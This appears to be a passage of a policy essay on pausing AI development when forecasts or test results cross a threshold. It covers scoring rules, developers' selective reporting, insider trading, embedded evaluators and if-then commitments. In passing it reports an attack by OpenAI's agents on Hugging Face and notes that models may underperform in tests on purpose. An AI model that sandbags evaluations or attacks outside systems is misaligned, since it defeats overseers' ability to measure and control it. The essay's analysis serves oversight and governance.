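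*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies of the method that Karger and other researchers published in 2021. The first randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary proper scoring, or to neither. Reciprocal scoring made their answers significantly more accurate than no scoring did. The answers were slightly less accurate than under proper scoring, but chance could explain that difference. People spent as much time and consulted as many sources under reciprocal scoring as under proper scoring.

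The results are encouraging, but according to the review, the experiment was closer to scoring people against a proxy than to true reciprocal scoring. The second study used questions whose answers nobody could observe, so it showed how the method would work in practice but could not test whether the forecasts were right. Neither study shows what would happen if forecasters had large stakes in a government's decision.

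Reciprocal scoring penalises people who know something the others do not. Suppose a developer's employee sees an alarming test result and believes the risk is 60%, but expects the other group's median to be 9%. Reporting 60% would cost her $1,000 × 0.51² = $260. She does best by reporting 9% and keeping the warning to herself, unless the rules let her share the evidence first. If everyone expects the others to report 5%, they can all report 5% and receive full payment, whatever the real risk is.

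Peer prediction is meant to prevent such empty agreement. It pays people based on how often they agree about the same case, minus how often their answers for different cases match. Suppose two evaluators assess many AI models. If they answer honestly, each calls half of the models dangerous, and they agree about the same model 80% of the time. Their answers for different models match 50% of the time, so they earn 30 points. If both instead call every model safe, their answers match 100% of the time in both comparisons, and they earn nothing.

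But they could do better by colluding. If half the models come from one company, both evaluators could call all of that company's models dangerous and all the others safe. They would always agree about the same model but match on different models only about half the time, so they would earn 50 points. A shared prejudice against the company would have the same effect without collusion.

The best field evidence comes from lending. York and colleagues report that Hussam and colleagues asked people to recommend borrowers in their own community and paid them for giving answers close to their peers'. The payments partly offset the incentive to lie for family members. Like interested forecasters, the recommenders had a stake in who got the money, but the stakes in an AI pause could be thousands of times larger. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer-prediction model designed to handle outside stakes.

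### Disasters after which nobody can collect

Human extinction would leave nobody to pay forecasters or collect the money. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% can therefore be paid only in the 80% of cases where extinction doesn't happen, and in all of those a report of 0% earns the most. She has the same incentive to report 0% as a forecaster whose report triggers a pause that prevents the event, even if no pause ever starts. In a prediction market, a "Yes" share in extinction would be worthless even to a trader who was certain that extinction was coming.

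Some people have tried to solve this by paying in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. A government could offer forecasters $900 now in return for $1,000 in a year. Someone who puts the risk of extinction within that year above 10% should accept.

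Anyone who would otherwise have to borrow at 11% interest might also accept such a deal. Its terms combine the risk of disaster with the forecaster's need for money, and interest would completely hide a 1% risk. The government would also have to collect from people who had expected not to be alive to pay.

Most forecasters could still collect their payments after a disaster that killed a million people, but the disaster might delay those payments for years, and investigators might never agree on whether AI was responsible. The government could avoid part of this problem by scoring forecasts of smaller incidents. It would then need to know how the risk of a small incident relates to the risk of a catastrophe, just as it would if it scored forecasts of a nearer event.

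### Which remedy asks the least

The remedies below run roughly from the least demanding to the most demanding.

| Remedy | What has to be true | Does it offset outside stakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer events | A pause doesn't stop them from resolving, forecasters can't control them, and the government roughly knows how they relate to the disaster | No |
| Set payment for a void question | The government only needs to know whether the risk is above the threshold | No |
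| Proxy forecasting | The government has secret, independent evidence and knows how reliable it is | No |
| Scoring against other forecasters | They expect one another to be honest and informed, and have no shared bias or agreement to lie | Only partly, in one lending study |
| Share of the government's gain | One trusted adviser makes the forecast, and the government can measure its own gains and losses | Only if the share is larger than the stake |
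| Boutilier's compensation | The government knows every stake almost exactly, and the decision doesn't change the event | Yes |
| Decision scoring | The government will sometimes continue development that it believes is dangerous | No |

A flat fee may be the best way to pay for the disaster forecast. Chen and colleagues note in the 2014 paper that a fixed payment is technically proper, although it gives forecasters no reason to try. It also gives them no reason to report zero, prefer a pause or copy one another. A government could pay for accuracy on nearer events, which would show who forecasts carefully, and pay the flat fee for the forecast that controls the pause. The government would lose little protection by doing this, since ordinary payments for accuracy barely deter people with large stakes from misreporting.

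## Developers' control over what forecasters can see

A government could keep every developer off its panel and still get the forecast a developer wanted, because developers control much of what forecasters know.

Suppose again that the risk of disaster is 20% if an existing model can pass a dangerous virology test and 2% if it can't. The developer has privately run the test, and the model passed. The forecasters haven't heard about this and think there is a 30% chance that the model would pass, so they honestly report

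0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%.

A pause that starts at 10% doesn't happen, although the developer has made no forecast and told no lies.

### Keeping the best models inside the company

The simplest way for a developer to hide a capability is to not release the model that has it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated set of measurements, covers only public models, and METR doesn't have the capacity to test all of those. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

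METR got some of that evidence between August and October 2026, when Anthropic gave it internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9. It also ruled out an argument that someone looking only at public models could make, that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and was otherwise as fast as before.

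The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that Greenblatt's upper figure could still be right, but forecasters did learn something from the internal data.

Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress, if AI is a plausible cause, as a sign that the company has crossed a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more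 likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside forecasters who read only that the threshold had not yet been crossed could not have known how close the company was.

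### Choosing what to measure

A developer can also run a test several times and publish the score that suits it. Scores vary from run to run, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If they follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five scores is below the true average by

∫ 5*x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁴ d*x* ≈ 1.16

standard deviations on average, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below *x*. If the standard deviation is four percentage points and the model's true score is 50%, the developer would publish about 45%.

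The last column of the table supposes that the true score is one standard deviation above the level that forecasters consider dangerous.

| Number of runs | Average understatement if the developer reports only the lowest score | Chance that the published score looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 97% |

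Forecasters who knew that the developer had run the test five times could add the 1.16 standard deviations back. With all five scores, they could average them and reduce the typical error to 0.45 standard deviations. A regulator could therefore require developers to register each test before running it, as medical researchers register clinical trials, and to hand over every result.

Registration wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a convenient measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives two figures for how much AI helps its staff. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. Brinsa reports that in October, staff said in informal polls that AI made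 them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR's estimate for the improvement of the models themselves was a factor of about two.

Other internal figures suggest the opposite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to show the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in work inside those companies. The length that some forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

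These numbers could all be correct because they measure different things. A developer could publish data like Naam's if it wanted a low forecast, or the staff polls if it wanted a high one.

Independent tests would limit this choice, but METR finds them increasingly hard to design. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Part of the reason, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that a computer can check whether code works, but success at choosing a new research direction is much harder to define and slower to confirm. METR has added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations and found none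 useful.

Tests that need expert judges are slow and expensive, so there will probably be fewer of them, and forecasters will depend more on what developers choose to share. Models may also underperform in tests, in which case even an honest developer would publish scores that are too low.

### FrontierMath

A developer can fund a benchmark or have access to its answers. OpenAI did both with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark. The public learned about the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from about 2% for earlier models. In January 2025, Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner, and admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally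 not to train on them. Epoch AI withheld about 50 solutions to test for cheating.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers. But the public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems in its own test. The released model was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December 2024.

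In 2024 OpenAI had good reason to want a high score, but under a forecast trigger it would probably want a low one, which it could get without having the answers. The gap between 10% and 25% suggests that a developer could lower its score by testing a weaker version of the model or giving it less computing power, and still report the result honestly.

### When results come out

Developers also influence when outsiders learn about a model. METR (2026) reached its conclusions about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. METR most recently estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows by about a third in seven weeks.

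That delay may not have been an attempt to hide anything, since the text came from the model's documentation. But a developer facing a trigger could use an ordinary delay to postpone a result's effect on the forecast. If the panel reports at the start of each quarter, a developer with an alarming result in late March could publish it in mid-April, and the official forecast wouldn't reflect it until July. Requiring developers to give the panel every result within a few days of the test, whatever the release date, would prevent this. The panel would have to keep some results confidential.

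### What staff can tell outsiders

Employees could tell forecasters about models and tests that their company hasn't disclosed, if they felt free to. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described a "chilling effect" there on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI.

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns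 or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

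In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while they worked. Balesni was trying to get companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive message in an executive's email, which she had permission to access for recruiting, and reported it within minutes.

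Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators if they don't know which rule their colleagues broke. The three researchers ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A forecast trigger would need similarly clear rules at every company it covered.

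California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It may not protect someone who tells a private evaluator such as METR about an alarming test. A government could fix this by protecting disclosures to the panel and its evaluators, and by covering information that would change a forecast even if it doesn't prove that anyone is in immediate danger.

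### Causing or delaying the forecast event

Developers can cause or delay many of the events that people forecast. If the question is whether any AI will score 80% on a test by December, the company with the best model can make the answer "no" by not running the test on it.

Paying forecasters for accuracy can make this worse. Suppose an employee on the panel thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious AI incident this year, and the government will pay her the usual $1,000 minus her Brier penalty. She gets $750 if she reports 50%, but $1,000 if she disables a safeguard to make the incident certain and reports 100%.

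The computer scientists Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied this problem in 2009 in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*. They looked for payment rules under which no forecaster gains by making the outcome worse. In this example, the government could add a $1,000 bonus if no incident occurs. The bonus doesn't depend on her report, so she still does best by reporting what she believes. If she thinks the probability of an incident is *p*, she expects

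$1,000 × (1 − *p*(1 − *p*)) + $1,000 × (1 − *p*) = $1,000 × (2 − 2*p* + *p*²),

which falls as *p* rises. She now expects $1,250 at a probability of 50%, and only $1,000 if she makes the incident certain.

With one forecaster, the bonus doubles the government's maximum cost, but with a group the increase can be much larger. A government can run a market in which the total reward for improving the price is $1,000, however many people trade. But if any of 20 traders could cause the incident and collect most of that reward, each of them needs a bonus, and the maximum cost rises to about $20,000. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of removing these incentives grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

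Their result covers only the bad incentives that the payments create. A developer that would lose $1 billion in a pause has a reason to delay a test even if nobody pays it for forecasting. Running the test itself on a fixed date would be cheaper for the government.

### Insider trading on AI questions

OpenAI has also fired an employee over prediction market trading. According to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

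Other insiders may have done the same. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales looked at signs such as account age and bet size, which justify suspicion but don't prove who placed the bets.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google employee with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket (ABC News, *'Survival is at stake'*, 2026). The bets were about what people searched for on Google, not AI capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Google put the employee on leave and said the information came from a tool available to all its staff, so many others could have placed the same bets.

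*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short online post, argues that prediction markets could show the public what is happening inside laboratories because they draw out insiders' private information. For example, an employee's bet might move a price within minutes of a test whose results her company won't publish for weeks.

But a market that controls a pause gives employees a reason to trade on reassuring news and keep quiet about alarming news. Suppose an employee sees a test result that should raise the forecast from 6% to 14%. She spends $5,000 on "Yes" shares, which pushes the price from 6 cents to 14 cents, and pays an average of 10 cents a share. Her 50,000 shares are now worth $7,000, so she expects a profit of $2,000. Suppose she would also lose $200,000 on her employer's stock in a pause. The trade is then not worthwhile if it raises the chance of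 a pause by more than one percentage point. If the test result were reassuring, she could both profit from the trade and protect her stock.

Insider trading can also drive away other traders, who don't want to bet against someone who already knows the answer. With fewer traders, manipulating the price costs less. An insider who has bet on a release date may also be able to delay the release.

Enforcing a ban is difficult. Kalshi, a large US prediction market, checks suspicious traders against social media, employment records and, for election markets, public lists of paid campaign staff, according to ABC News. The company opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it exceeded that number in the first three months of 2026. There is no public list of people who know how a training run is going, and employees can pass that information to friends.

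Insider trading probably does more good in a market that only informs people than in one that can trigger a pause. For a trigger, it would be better to ban employees from trading on questions about their own company and give them a protected way to send evidence to the panel, perhaps with a reward. The panel could also watch prices on other markets and, if the price of an AI question jumped without any news, ask developers what had changed.

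### Disclosure laws and the price of concealment

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law already require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. California's SB 53 goes further on unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries would be valuable to a panel, but the public has no right to see them. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but these reports help forecasters only after something has gone wrong.

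The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI and to fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. Its rules mostly apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a model that an American laboratory uses only internally may fall outside them.

None of these laws requires a developer to publish every run of every test, and the fines may be too small to deter violations. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If hiding a test result avoids a pause that would cost $1 billion, a developer would rather pay the fine even if it were certain to be caught.

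The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If hiding a result were worth $1 billion to that company, the fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of being caught was above two-thirds. If the chance were 20%, the fine would have to be at least $5 billion. Anthropic proposes that US penalties should also depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Regulators would still need a way to find out what a company hadn't told them.

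### Embedded evaluators

One way to find out is to put outsiders inside the company. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, writing that embedded evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. It also noted that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Korbak and colleagues write that Sam Altman publicly committed OpenAI to providing employee-like access on 12 September.

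This is a big improvement on earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to test the model. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

METR's November assessment drew on much more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, staffing and AI use. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but they wouldn't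 have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Using benchmark scores alone, METR got 1.9, and other reasonable ways of analysing those scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the embedded METR team's conclusions. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can require METR to remove some sensitive findings. In the November assessment, METR could give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the things METR saw but couldn't describe.

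Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate worry for anyone who wants AI to slow down. METR was allowed to disclose where redactions had affected its conclusions, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing. But forecasters estimating whether the true speed-up was 1.3x or 3x had to trust METR. The obvious remedy is to let a government panel read the unredacted report in confidence.

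Other weaknesses are harder to fix while the arrangement is voluntary. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

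Bank supervisors have a legal right of access, so they don't depend on a bank's goodwill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could give these evaluators the right to see unreleased models and every test result, much as Abaluck would let his AI evaluators read laboratories' files.

### Counting missing data towards firing

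A trigger could treat a missing required result as the worst possible result. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave the basic argument for assuming the worst about undisclosed evidence in 1981. Suppose five developers have private evidence that puts the risk from their models at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If forecasters assume that a silent developer has the average risk of 6%, the developers at 2% and 4% will publish their evidence. The average among the others is then 8%, so the developer at 6% publishes too. That raises the average to 9%, so the developer at 8% publishes. Only the developer at 10% stays silent, and forecasters can infer that its risk is the highest.

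People may not be suspicious enough for this to work. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people tended to guess that undisclosed information was better than it was. A fixed rule that treats undisclosed information as unfavorable would not depend on forecasters being suspicious.

The argument fails when results are often missing for innocent reasons. Suppose a quarter of models would pass the virology test, and developers hide every pass but publish every failure except those missing for reasons beyond their control.

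| Share of failures missing for innocent reasons | Chance that a missing result hides a pass | Correct forecast of disaster when the result is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% |
| 20% | 63% | 13% |
| 60% | 36% | 8% |

If 60% of failures are missing for innocent reasons, a rule that treats every missing result as a pass would trigger a pause set for a 10% forecast when the correct forecast is only 8%. Such gaps are likely to be common, because METR skips some releases for lack of capacity and a model can be too capable for existing tests to measure.

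The rule could therefore excuse a missing result if an independent evaluator confirmed the reason before the deadline and the developer let the government run a replacement test within, say, two weeks. Until then, the panel could make its own estimate. Developers who simply refused would be treated as if they had the worst result.

A developer that has fallen behind might want an industry-wide pause, and the rule would let it help to start one by withholding its own results. Missing data should therefore count only towards stopping the developer that failed to provide them.

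## Forecast triggers compared with evidence triggers

If forecasters depend on developers' test results anyway, a government could act directly on those results, without anyone having to agree on a probability first. But an evidence trigger of this kind can easily fire too late, and avoiding that requires a forecast.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

The best-known evidence trigger for AI is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then the developer delays release or further development until certain safeguards are in place.

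Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire, and his main example is the ability to coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this ability must make sure that even determined users can't get this help, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model. If the developer can't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even store it.

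*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests six tripwires, including much faster discovery of software flaws and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky looked for capabilities with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also wanted capabilities whose safeguards would be difficult to put in place, because developers can adopt easy safeguards straight away.

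Testing for a tripwire is hard. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could substitute a harmless pathogen, but that is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests consisted of questions about biology or chemistry for the model to answer. A model that does badly on these questions almost certainly can't coach a novice, but one that does well may not be able to either.

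Easy tests therefore become less useful as models improve. Karnofsky wants developers to prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model succeeded, the developer should assume it might well have crossed the tripwire.

### Coordinated pausing

An if-then commitment by one company doesn't stop its rivals from building the same capability. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that all developers should stop work when one of them gets a dangerous result.

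1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer investigates and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that stopped it.

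The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising for now, and think the law should eventually require pauses. A contract might break competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products.

They don't say how dangerous a capability must be before work should stop. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". People with very different views of what counts as sufficiently dangerous could all agree with that statement.

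Developers could also use the scheme against one another. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a lagging one might do so to catch up, as Alaga and Schuett point out. Either could do it just by arranging for its own model to fail. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. Requiring an independent evaluator to repeat the result would also help.

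### The case for acting on results

A test result is harder to fake than a probability. The supporter who could start the pause for $32.40 only had to report a different probability. To change a test result, she would have to alter the model, the test or the records, and another evaluator could rerun the test.

Evidence triggers also avoid most of the problems with paying forecasters. If a model has passed a test of dangerous virology skills, that remains true whether or not a pause follows, and the government doesn't need to wait for a disaster to find out who was right.

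Like the Institute for Progress, Karnofsky expects sceptics to accept a strict rule if they think its condition is far off. Sceptics would have less reason to support a forecast trigger, because a panel they distrust could stop development even if no dangerous model existed.

### The safety margin

Abaluck objects that a demonstrated capability may be a poor guide to danger. The demonstration may also come after AI has made a dangerous advance in an ability nobody was measuring.

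Even if the test measures the right ability, safeguards take time to build. Suppose they take six months. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, AI's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that models complete half the time, will meanwhile grow by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2.

Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The trigger then has to fire at 50 hours for the safeguards to be ready in time.

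Testing adds to the delay. METR says that measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one or two weeks. A company that tests periodically may not notice for months that its model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed and lower-quality tests. With six months between tests and six months to build safeguards, the margin has to cover a year of progress, which is a factor of 10, so the trigger would have to fire at a time horizon of 16 hours.

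### The forecast inside the margin

To choose a margin, the government has to forecast how fast AI will improve and how long the safeguards will take. The table shows how many times lower than the dangerous level the trigger has to be.

| Time horizon doubles every | Safeguards take 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 | 10 | About 100 |

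The average doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was roughly seven months. A developer could argue that the recent speed-up is temporary and that the government should use the longer record. If safeguards take six months to build, that would move the trigger from 50 hours to 88. If progress then continued at the recent pace, models would reach 160 hours in about three months, when the safeguards were only half finished. An advocate of a pause could argue that progress is about to double in speed again, which would put the trigger at 16 hours, a level public models have already passed.

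This is the same dispute that interested forecasters would have on a panel, but with fewer protections. Nobody discloses a stake, pools the estimates or scores them afterwards, and the outcome of the dispute looks like a technical detail.

Anthropic's experience shows how weak this hidden forecast can be. Its first policy called for a sixfold margin, measured in computing power and efficiency. In its 2024 review, it admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin. It couldn't predict the margin confidently with the techniques it had, so it relied on observations and "rough predictions". It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but thought it might need proper quantitative predictions later.

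Experts can get the pace badly wrong too. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Seven weeks later she thought this was much too low, because METR, where she works, had already measured one model at about 12 hours.

That measurement was also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. A government with a 50-hour trigger could not have told whether the model had already crossed it or whether, at a doubling time of 3.6 months, models were still almost a year away from it.

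METR has since added harder tasks, but the results still depend on how long people take to do them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. An error of that size would only move the margin for six months' warning between about 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons themselves were much less certain. If the people METR timed were systematically too slow or too fast, by about as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is equivalent to 4.3 months of progress, so a trigger meant to give six months' warning might give less than two.

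### Bending the test

Interested parties can influence which test the trigger uses. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark extrapolations of task length and OpenAI's internal figure, which equals about 18 months of progress at METR's pace. A developer that persuaded the government to use the internal figure, without changing the threshold, would delay the trigger by that long. The developer might have the better argument, since real work is closer to what people care about than benchmarks are.

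A mistake in the test can have the same effect without any manipulation. In 2016 Malawi had drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that used satellite rainfall data and a model to estimate how many people needed help. The estimate was about 20,000, when more than 6 million people were short of food. The model was based on a slower-maturing kind of maize than most farmers grew. The agency corrected the model and paid $8.1 million, but the payment came months after the government had declared a disaster.

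Developers can also train a model to get safe results on known tests without making it safe. Alaga and Schuett recommend secret questions and long tests that involve people, because these are harder to prepare for. They also want checks that the model a company releases is the one the auditors tested, because OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one outsiders had examined. Choosing which tests to run and which results to publish would distort an evidence trigger even more directly than it would distort a forecast.

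### Bending the standard of proof

A government also has to decide how sure it must be that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true speed-up at Anthropic falls within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose also that later estimates are just as uncertain, and that a trigger fires when the rate doubles.

| What the rule requires before it fires | METR's central estimate when it fires |
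|---|---|
| 95% confidence that the rate has doubled | About 3.0 |
| The rate has more likely than not doubled | 2.0 |
| The developer cannot show with 95% confidence that the rate has not doubled | About 1.3 |

A lobbyist who got the bottom row's wording replaced with the top row's would more than double the level at which the trigger fires, without changing the test or the official threshold.

People disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, a doubling of the normal rate. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public report with the policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed it already. She had not worked on the report or seen the redacted evidence. That evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much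 of it has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them.

An evidence trigger without a specified test depends on somebody's judgment, much as a forecast does. Anthropic makes that judgment about its own models, and it is the company with the most to lose. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also says that the company can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

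### Moving a threshold when it is near

The same threshold shows how much a small change of wording can matter. In February 2026 Anthropic described it as AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April it explained that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling the productivity of its researchers. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

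The two readings are far apart. Cotra points out that capabilities also depend on computing power, so doubling the overall rate of progress might require researchers to find better methods two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' labour. In her simple model, experiments and labour matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. She thinks the true figure is now nearer ten, because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

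In Anthropic's poll that March, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. If the threshold had been a doubling of productivity, and if the staff's estimates were right, the company would have crossed it before clarifying the wording.

Anthropic may well have meant this all along, and overall progress is probably the better measure of danger. But outsiders can't easily tell a clarification from a retreat when it comes just as the threshold approaches. They had some reason to be suspicious, because the company had recently dropped its pledge to stop training at a fixed threshold, as Semafor reported.

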